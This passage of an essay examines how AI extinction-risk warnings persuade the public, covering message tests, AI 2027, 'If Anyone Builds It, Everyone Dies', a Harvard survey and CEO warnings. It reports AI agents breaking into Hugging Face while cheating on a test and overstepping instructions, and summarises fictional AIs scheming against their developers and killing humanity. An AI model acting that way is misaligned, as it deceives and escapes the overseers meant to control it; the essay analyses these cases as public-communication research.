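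Some of the experts' criticism is also out of date. In 2020, AI was far from being able to hack its way out of confinement as a computer does in a film, but by July 2026 it was much closer. Films still mislead people about motive, because their machines often hate or fear humans, while the agents in the Hugging Face case were trying to satisfy a test. Someone who expects a malevolent robot may not recognise the danger from software pursuing a badly chosen goal.

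Anirudh Dinesh's Reboot Democracy essay, *The Halitosis of Our Times*, makes a related complaint about words such as "rogue", "escape" and "scheme". Dinesh argues that they make engineering failures seem mysterious and help companies sell their products. His example is OpenAI's account of the incident, which translated the agents' message "MODAL_FUNCTION_RCE_DISCOVERED" into a first-person sentence about having discovered a way to run code remotely. He is convincing about what such language hides, but the language may have little effect on readers. Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's views.

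Science fiction is therefore most likely to help when a speaker can pair it with a real event. The film gives people a plot they can follow, and the event gives them a reason to take that plot seriously. Without a real event, the only example that comes to mind may be a fictional one. Participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' satellite experiment often complained that their stories, which had no real case to support them, were implausible. This explanation fits both results, but no experiment has yet compared the same warning with and without the films, and with and without a real case.

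### The optimistic script

The opposing script said AI would rapidly improve health and longevity, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use and didn't see it as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

The experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed had similar complaints about positive stories, which they found too optimistic or close to magic. Even Amodei, whose company sells AI, seems to agree. In remarks that Willison (2026) posted on his blog on 16 August, Amodei said that promising AI will cure cancer had become a cliché and that most people think it is deceptive.

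The warning still might not beat every reply. The weak arguments that Engagious lists are all promises of future benefits, and none is a rebuttal of the Hugging Face story. An opponent who had read Townhall could accept that the incident was serious, blame the engineers, and ask why the government needs new powers in response. That reply would appeal to the same distrust of bureaucracy that made conservatives hesitate in both rounds.

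## A dated scenario and a book: AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Engagious could build its August script around a real break-in at Hugging Face. The two best-known warnings of 2025 came out before that incident, so their writers had to convince readers of a catastrophe that had no precedent. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, follows dated events to the point where humanity either loses control of AI or keeps it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September, gives no dates. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that people can predict this without knowing how it would happen.

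### A chronicle with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, so each system helps build the next. By March 2027 it has an AI that programs better than its best engineers. By September its newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and is secretly working against the company. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

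The story splits here into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill most people, then sends drones after the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control.

Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, fills the website version with figures that nobody could know in advance. In 2026 the world's AI draws 38 gigawatts of power. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, and 20% name AI as the country's most important problem by October. Such details make the scenario read like a report of events that have already happened. The writers also include the reader's likely objection, that AI sounds like science fiction, in the plot. In May 2027 most politicians and journalists underestimate AI partly for that reason, and they turn out to be wrong.

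The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, each starting from the one before, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. They state that the scenario is a prediction and that neither ending is a recommendation. Few readers will take it that way, since nearly everyone dies in the ending marked red but not in the one marked green.

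The real recommendations came later. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Larsen, one of the scenario's co-authors, on a plan for an international deal under which the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown. Under the plan, development that might otherwise take a year would take perhaps a decade.

AI 2027 gets part of its authority from an earlier scenario. In August 2021 Kokotajlo used the same step-by-step method to write "What 2026 Looks Like", which correctly predicted several developments before ChatGPT existed, including $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said that reality had stayed closer to the story than he expected. That record is a good reason to take the method seriously for the first few years of a forecast, but it is weaker evidence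 for 2027 and beyond, where the team itself calls its forecast much less well grounded.

### An endpoint told through parables

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has two main steps. The first is that an AI trained to be helpful will end up wanting something that merely coincided with helpfulness during training. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, a process called gradient descent, rather than by writing goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for having offspring and produced people who love ice cream. The second step is that engineers get only one chance. They can test their methods on AI too weak to resist them, but the methods have to work on AI strong enough to kill everyone.

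*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes most of its argument through stories. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile but detailed review by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), found that the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company. One of the book's three parts is a single story about an AI called Sable.

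Kokotajlo's team offered the plot of AI 2027 as a best guess, so a reader who finds one month unbelievable has found a problem with the forecast. But Yudkowsky and Soares use the Sable story to illustrate one way their conclusion could come true. A reader can find that story unbelievable and still accept the conclusion, and the story being gripping is little evidence that the conclusion is correct.

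### Why a detailed story can feel more likely

Adding details to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each detail is one more thing that has to happen. This is called the conjunction effect. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, against 0.14% in the first group. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

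*AI 2027* gives reasons of this kind for every month. Suppose its race ending needed only five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had. The chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and with ten such steps it would be about 11%. But a reader would find each step likely, and might well think the ending likely too.

Multiplying in this way can also mislead, because a catastrophe may have more than one possible route. If ten routes each have a 3% chance and no two can happen together, the total is 30%, even though a forecast of any one route would probably be wrong. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans, and hope that presenting them publicly will build support for preventive measures. Such a list could help build that support, because people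 tend to judge a category more probable once someone has spelled out its parts, as Tversky and Derek Koehler found in 1994. The list may correct an estimate that was too low because nobody had thought of the routes, or it may push the estimate too high.

The totals depend heavily on how the routes are related.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, all necessary, 80% each | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
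| Ten routes, 3% each, no two of which can happen together | 10 × 3% | 30% |
| Ten independent routes, 3% each, which may overlap | 1 − 0.97¹⁰ | 26% |
| Ten separate routes that all need one shared step with a 60% chance, and 5% each after that | 60% × 10 × 5% | 30% |
| The same ten routes if the shared step has a 20% chance | 20% × 10 × 5% | 10% |

The last two rows matter most for the dispute about AI. In most stories about AI killing everyone, people build a very capable AI with goals they did not intend and cannot correct. Someone who doubts this step should lower the probability of all ten routes at once, and an eleventh route will barely change their mind. A long list is therefore most persuasive to people who already accept that step.

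### Whether the end is easier to predict than the way there

Yudkowsky has defended his approach by claiming that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. His supporters give the example of a chess game against the best computer program, where nobody can predict which moves the program will make but everyone knows it will win. Another example is a single radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. It will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when.

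The claim has to be true in one sense, because an endpoint includes every route to it and so is at least as probable as any one of them. But an endpoint can be more probable than each route and still be unlikely. In the example with ten routes, someone who predicts catastrophe is wrong 70% of the time. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is right only if nearly every route ends in catastrophe, which the arithmetic can't show.

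The chess player can predict the outcome from having seen thousands of games, and the physicist from knowing the law of decay. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument say that nothing comparable exists for superhuman AI. They add that a good theory of the distant future usually makes some predictions about the years before it. Climate scientists who forecast 2100 also predict what 2040 and 2070 should look like, even though they can't predict the weather next Tuesday.

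Barnett and his co-authors press this point hardest. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work, so they have an interest in the answer, but their objection should be judged on its merits. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against humanity. When Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot may act friendly for many reasons, Barnett and his colleagues reply that the same is true of a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies. He might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should think so without evidence. They conclude that a theory that fits both friendly and unfriendly behaviour can't be tested until it is too late.

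They also attack the two steps of the argument directly. Evolution could shape human brains only through genes, which hold none of what a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network. They think this makes training much more like bringing up a child, who usually absorbs the values of the surrounding culture. On the claim that there is only a single chance, they expect AI to pass through a long stage in which it is powerful enough to cause trouble but not to win. They compare this to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world. During that stage, engineers could find and fix problems as they did with cars and planes.

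One reply is that the objection works in both directions. If "AI will turn on us once it is strong enough" and "AI will stay friendly" predict the same behaviour from today's chatbots, then that behaviour can't confirm the reassuring theory any more than the alarming one. A commenter on the Barnett and colleagues essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made another reply, objecting to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. Both replies are fair, but they give better support to the claim that catastrophe is possible than to the claim that it is nearly certain. If the evidence so far can't separate the two theories, readers have little reason to accept the near-certainty expressed in the book's title.

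Later events have not settled this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went far beyond their instructions, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. They were also cheating to do well on a test, a risk that Barnett and colleagues had listed among the most plausible because smaller cases already existed.

### What an outsider finds believable

The linguist Emily Bender (2025), in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, compares *AI 2027* to fan fiction, which can skip the introductions because its readers already know the characters and their world. She thinks Kokotajlo's team did the same with a world that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had imagined, and that the scenario makes sense only to people who know that world and its logic. She objects to presenting fan fiction as non-fiction to influence policymakers, though she has nothing against the genre itself.

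This objection is about narrative coherence, and it identifies a real weakness. Several turns in the plot seem natural only to readers who already know the ideas behind them. The most important is that an AI trained to succeed at tasks would come to want influence and would conceal it. Kokotajlo's team added long boxes explaining how training works and what goals an AI might acquire, but it is unclear how many readers open them. Green and Brock's method would be a good way to test Bender's claim. Researchers could ask people with and without a background in the subject to circle false notes in the scenario, then compare the passages they mark.

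In an online discussion of the same problem among people who worry about AI, one proposed a "Mom test", which asks whether the writer's mother would believe the story. The proposer's mother would not believe that an AI could talk her into anything. The proposer wanted the AI's method to be as conventional as possible, which ruled out boiling oceans. Biological weapons were also a bad choice, because she would then have to accept two unfamiliar dangers instead of one.

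Others in the discussion disagreed, pointing out that an AI would not have to persuade everyone, only enough people, and that most of us can think of some group that has fallen for nonsense. One participant had talked to British civil servants about biological weapons in 2023 and found they took the threat seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues' message test also counts against the ban, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well with ordinary Americans.

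The most useful suggestion was to begin with human motives. A story in which AI kills everyone because its goals are hard to specify seems arbitrary to people who have never thought about such goals. The story is much more familiar if companies and governments put AI in charge of factories and weapons because they are greedy, reckless or afraid of falling behind. *AI 2027* handles motives well until its last act. OpenBrain's managers have evidence that Agent-4 is working against them but hesitate because a rival is close, which is easy to believe for anyone who has worked in an office. The biological weapons and drones in the last act are much harder to believe, and a reader who gives up there may forget how plausible the rest was.

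Beginning with people also has a drawback. If greed and haste cause the disaster, a listener may decide the remedy is better people in charge, or a win for the right country, and never accept that the AI itself is dangerous. Townhall's article blamed OpenAI's engineers for the Hugging Face attack, so its readers could draw a similar conclusion. The Mom test is also only a rule of thumb, based on one person's guesses about one listener. The people in the discussion did not try their stories on a sample of outsiders.

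### Who read them, and what a date costs

Within weeks of the publication of *AI 2027*, Vice President J.D. Vance said in an interview that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Soares reports in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that some of his friends took this as a bad sign, while he was pleased that Vance was discussing the real problem. Both reactions can be right, because the scenario had evidently made the danger worth discussing for Vance but had not convinced him that stopping was possible.

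Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended AI 2027 for the questions it raises, while making clear that nobody can predict the future. The AI Futures Project's own round-up of reactions lists a page-by-page video that drew 575 comments and a podcast host who called the scenario a masterpiece. People who liked the scenario are bound to be prominent in such a list. In China, where the website was available without special software, many posts about the scenario got few views or comments.

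The scenario's precise date made it easy to discuss but also easy to mock. Later in 2025, Kokotajlo pushed his forecasts back. In a post titled *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario fiction and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was annoyed at having been misled. On 22 November, the AI Futures Project added a note to the website to explain that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year when they published, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

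The distinction is sound but hard to convey in a title. A forecaster might give the event a 2% chance of happening before 2027, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. The most likely year is then 2027, but there is an 85% chance that the event doesn't happen that year, and the cumulative probability reaches 50% only in 2030.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, argued that always choosing the most plausible next step leaves out wars, tariffs, scandals and everything else that delays real projects. Adding a few such events would make the story more realistic overall but less likely to be right in its details, because each event is improbable. The researcher predicted that people would look back and say the scenario had been too fast, and wished its writers had warned of this more visibly than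 in a footnote.

Moving the forecast to a later date does not refute the scenario, and as of October 2026 the year in its title had not begun. Still, critics have treated the two works somewhat unfairly. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making claims that nobody can check, yet Kokotajlo's team, which made claims that anyone can check to the month, was criticized as soon as it revised one. The obvious lesson for campaigners is to stop giving dates, which protects the message but makes it a worse forecast.

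The book also reached many readers and made the New York Times bestseller list. Before publication, Soares had seen a real chance that politicians, journalists and neighbours would be taking extinction seriously by the end of the year, but this probably did not happen. In *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026), an introduction to a podcast episode with Soares, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote that people had begun using AI for work and children's birthday parties and had moved on from the end of the world. This is one organisation's impression, but it suggests that a bestseller can succeed with its readers without much changing public attention to its subject.

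### The case for saying it plainly

The book and its title followed from the 2024 communications strategy of MIRI, where Soares is president. The strategy's goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI. Its main audience was policymakers and their advisers, especially those with national security experience, followed by the general public. The projects MIRI was considering included a short, powerful book for general readers. MIRI left protests to other groups, which it thought were better suited to them.

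People had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas considered respectable in politics. MIRI gave three reasons for refusing. First, many organisations were already offering a watered-down message, and few were offering a candid one. Second, audiences notice political manipulation and are tired of it. Third, politicians will never pass a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown unless they understand that the alternative is death, including their own children's. MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings, and hoped that a reputation for honesty would be worth more in the long run.

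The third reason is the strongest, and it fits the results from Johanna and Engagious, which suggested that fear of catastrophe matters more to support for a pause than to support for milder measures. Someone who wants safety tests can argue for them by talking about jobs and children, but job losses are unlikely to be reason enough to halt the whole field.

Soares adds evidence from his own experience. At one dinner he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them, and the boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity within three years. Early readers of the book were also warmer than Soares had expected. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one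 gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Others who responded included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, geneticist George Church and actor Stephen Fry.

Soares acknowledges that few celebrities answered his unsolicited emails, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. He and Yudkowsky had only very distant connections to people such as Bernanke, and no earlier relationship with many of those who praised the book, so friendship probably doesn't explain the warm response. But the mildest reactions agreed only that the issue deserves discussion, which is a much weaker claim than that everyone will die. Some members of Congress liked the blunt message and praised the book in private, but would not do so in public because they expected that repeating the message would hurt them.

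A dispute over a California bill shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. SB 1047 would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to ask for much tougher rules. One drafter concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed. Soares concluded that it had been too mild, because people who believed everyone was about to die would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations. The endorsements later made the drafter less sure, though he or she pointed out that a message that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

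The opposite view is that a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts most people off before they open the book. The message tests described earlier support this for single sentences, since extinction came last in the American ranking and far behind other harms in the British trial. The title is a single sentence, and many more people will see it than will read the book. Johanna's readers also found the most frightening article the least credible, and it was milder than "everyone dies".

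Confidence can help a speaker, as Soares says, but a confident speaker can also start to treat the claim as obvious. Listeners who don't find it obvious may then feel that the speaker thinks they're stupid. Soares partly separates the two. He uses "courage" to mean saying what one believes, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

The book's title is better than its critics allow in one respect. Its "if" implies a remedy, which is that nobody should build the thing. In Witte's terms, readers learn what would work but not how one person could help bring it about, which is much harder to convey in a title.

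### An evening at Harvard

The evidence for Soares's view comes mostly from people whom he or Yudkowsky approached. In March 2026 he tried the argument on an audience and measured the result. He reported it in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, written with Greg Kestin, a physicist and science educator at Harvard. Both researchers had taken part in the event, Soares as the speaker and Kestin as the moderator.

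Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered beforehand, for example that AI trained on human writing might be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes afterwards. People answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after.

About 180 people came. Of these, 129 filled in the first survey and 113 the second, but only 89, roughly half the audience, could be matched across both. Among those 89, the mean estimate of existential risk rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose among seven ranges, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time,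 and six gave a lower one.

Those who said they had known least beforehand moved most.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The rest of the pattern is plausible, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from them. All four groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People surprised by the talk may have decided afterward that they had known little, which would produce some of the same pattern.

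There was no control group, but only about an hour passed between the two surveys, so outside news is unlikely to have caused the change. The event as a whole probably did change people's answers, though it is less certain that it changed their beliefs. They had just heard a speaker argue for a high number, in a room full of people who had come to hear him, and anonymous polling removes only some of that pressure. People who were unimpressed may also have left without filling in the second survey. Soares's talk, Kestin's objections and the audience's questions all came between the two surveys, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

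The result is also limited because the volunteers had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before it started, 93% of them agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median probability of 5%, though the Harvard survey also told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People repelled by such a title had stayed at home, so the study can't show how many of them there are or whether the talk would have persuaded them.

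A better test would need only a few changes. The organisers could invite people to an evening on the future of AI without giving the title, admit a random half of the applicants, and survey both halves a month later. They could also send some applicants *AI 2027* instead, which would be the first test of whether a dated scenario or an argument changes more minds.

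## Warnings from the heads of AI companies

Soares runs a nonprofit that wants the most advanced AI development to stop, so people have little reason to suspect him of promoting AI products. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other company leaders give similar warnings about systems they build and sell. Their position could make them more persuasive than Soares, because people tend to believe statements that could hurt the speaker, which lawyers call statements against interest. A chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone seems to invite regulation and frighten off customers.

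But people can also take the same warning as praise, since a system that could wipe out humanity must be extremely powerful. A tobacco executive who admits that cigarettes cause cancer doesn't gain customers, because the cancer risk isn't what attracts smokers. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the one that customers pay for. For example, a bank's security team and a thief could both use a system that finds flaws in software.

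### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field. Trippenbach and colleagues think it won more public and media attention than any other warning of its kind, but they see little strong evidence that such publicity made the public more interested in regulating AI.

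Signing required little of the company leaders, because the statement proposed no law and committed its signatories to nothing. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had called for much more in an open letter, which proposed a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the letter drew over 30,000 signatures. Elon Musk signed it, though Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

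In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but it also justifies what his company did. A cynic would conclude that the three leaders endorse warnings only when their business can carry on as before.

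### A model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a small group of organisations, saying the model was too good at finding security weaknesses. Anthropic claimed the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* pointed out that nobody outside the company could verify the claims at the time.

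Altman called this "fear-based marketing". He compared it to building a bomb, announcing that you were about to drop it on people, and then offering to sell a $100 million shelter to those you picked as customers. He also thought fear was an effective way to justify leaving control of AI to one company that considers itself trustworthy.

His accusation has the same weakness as the warning he was attacking, because he runs Anthropic's main rival and gains if people dismiss Anthropic's claims. He had also signed the 2023 statement. But he was right that a restricted release can be good for business, because it creates publicity and makes access feel like a privilege.

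Holding back a model can also be expensive. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of this class for the general public, on 9 June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic also lost sales during those months.

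Warnings about software flaws have an advantage over warnings about extinction because people can check them. Once a company discloses a flaw, the software's makers can confirm that it exists. Nobody can confirm a forecast of extinction in this way, so the audience must rely much more on its opinion of the speaker.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve AI more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because companies were using it to help build the next generation. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds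 of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposes three steps and does not ask anyone to stop training models. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees to check whether it keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

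The essay also contains plenty of praise for AI. It opens with Amodei's belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A month earlier, he had called promises to cure cancer a cliché. He acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that favours it.

Altman, who had mocked Anthropic's warning in April, now said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." The agreement of three competitors makes it less likely that Anthropic's warning was a trick to gain an advantage over the other two. All three could still benefit from it, since each sells AI.

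Others disagreed about what Amodei was doing. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, interpretations ranged from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's sale of shares to a proposal far too weak for the danger. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had already confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to American regulators.

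### The argument that warnings are advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. A company exaggerates what its technology can do, and critics accept the exaggeration but call the result terrible instead of wonderful. One of his examples was criticism of social media companies that accepted their claims that they could steer people's behaviour. The critics get attention and research grants, and the company gets free confirmation that its product works without anyone asking whether it does.

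Vinsel aimed the term "criti-hype" mainly at academics and journalists. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later essay in which he complains that such researchers study fashionable new technologies instead of those already causing harm. Applying the term to company leaders makes the charge more serious, because the same person then supplies both the hype and the criticism. Bristow and colleagues list it among the words that people concerned with present harms have used to dismiss talk of extinction. Bristow and colleagues also treat the question of whether AI companies benefit from such talk as an open dispute.

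In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the best recent case that these warnings help sell AI. AI is enormously expensive, its business model is still speculative, and OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares at valuations around a trillion dollars. Serazio argues that investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. He adds that such a technology would also seem able to handle routine office work like email.

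Serazio argues that a warning can be advertising even if the danger is real and the speaker does not intend to advertise. He was responding partly to Jacob Coxon, who had said on leaving Anthropic that his warning was no marketing stunt. Serazio does not accuse the people who warn of lying. His argument is harder to answer than that accusation would be, because proof that a leader is sincere would not refute it. It is also less damaging, because it gives no reason to think the danger is small.

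Quartz found a similar double meaning in an essay Amodei published in January 2026, which reads both as a threat assessment and as a way of positioning his company. The essay uses his phrase for future AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 12 times, and the phrase would work just as well in marketing material.

In another version of the argument, leaders warn about AI in order to get regulation that protects their companies from competition. Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford compulsory tests, resident evaluators and waiting periods much more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. Whether regulation would limit competition is easier to check than a leader's motive, because people can read the proposed rules. Amodei wants his to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small firms but not a newcomer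 that gets close.

### What the argument leaves unexplained

Many people who warn about extinction don't sell AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Soares wants the industry to stop. Vinsel might answer that they gain attention, but experts who warn about real dangers gain attention too. Self-interest may explain why company leaders repeat the warning, but it can't explain why so many others made it, in some cases years before the companies existed.

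A motive also doesn't make a claim false. A locksmith who says burglaries are rising wants to sell locks, but we can check his claim against the burglary figures. For AI, the equivalent is evidence from people outside the companies. Hugging Face and outside investigators confirmed the July attack, so that part of Amodei's case doesn't depend on trusting him. His forecast for the following six to twelve months depends much more on his judgement.

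Another reply to the claim that the warnings are advertising is that they seem to hurt the industry's standing. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay. In the survey, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since polling on the question began in March, and 11% thought the effect was positive. The survey also found that 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

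But the survey can't show that the warnings caused the negative opinions. The share of negative opinions had risen by only three points since August, which could be chance in surveys of this size, and the Hugging Face attack had been in the news too. People also wanted roughly what Amodei proposed. In the same survey, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A leader who calls for a slower pace may therefore damage the industry's reputation while improving his own.

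Investors also hear the warnings, and they evidently did not mind them much, since Anthropic's shares began trading in November in what Reuters called a record-breaking debut. Serazio's own research suggests that companies address the public differently. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, with offers to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If fear of extinction made ordinary people want AI, companies would presumably use it in their commercials. The argument that the warnings are a sales pitch is therefore more convincing about investors than about the wider public, whom Serazio also has in mind.

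### Few experiments vary the messenger

No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same warning about AI when it is attributed to a chief executive, an independent scientist, a former employee or a government official. Such an experiment would be easy to run.

The closest study to a test of warnings from company heads is Brodeur and colleagues' study of AI's energy use, in which a scientist and a journalist were about equally persuasive. But neither of those messengers sells AI, and the subject was not catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts each read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading textbook on AI, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; the fourth was a WIRED article that did not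 mention extinction. Because the texts differed as well as the authors, the survey can't separate the effect of the writer from that of the writing. The dial tests of summer 2026, in which conservatives found company leaders unconvincing, can't isolate the messenger's effect either.

Older experiments on other subjects show that the source of a message can affect how persuasive it is. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles, attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. For example, they attributed an article on atomic submarines to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Immediately afterwards, a net share of over a fifth of opinions had shifted towards the article's position when the source was trustworthy, compared with under a tenth when it was untrustworthy. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared,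 apparently because people remembered the argument better than who had made it.

A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams is closer to the case of AI leaders. Students read an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, which would be bad for him.

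An AI executive who asks for tougher rules could benefit in the same way, but only with listeners who think the rules would hurt him. Someone who has read Serazio may think they would help him. An experiment could therefore vary who gives the warning and whether people first read that such warnings help sell AI. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two messengers would take about 700 people in each group. Researchers could also test the sales-pitch argument directly by showing investors or business customers a product description with and without a warning, then asking what they would pay for the product.

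### Why a sacrifice is better evidence than a warning

Even without such experiments, a reader can work out how much a warning should change their mind about a leader's sincerity. The answer depends on how much more often sincere leaders would give that warning than self-serving leaders would. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose there are 200 leaders, 100 sincere and 100 self-serving. If 80 of the sincere leaders issue warnings, and 60 of the self-serving ones do so because warnings are good for business, then 80 of the 140 leaders who warn are sincere, or 57%. Hearing a leader warn should therefore raise a listener's estimate that the leader is sincere only slightly, from 50% to 57%.

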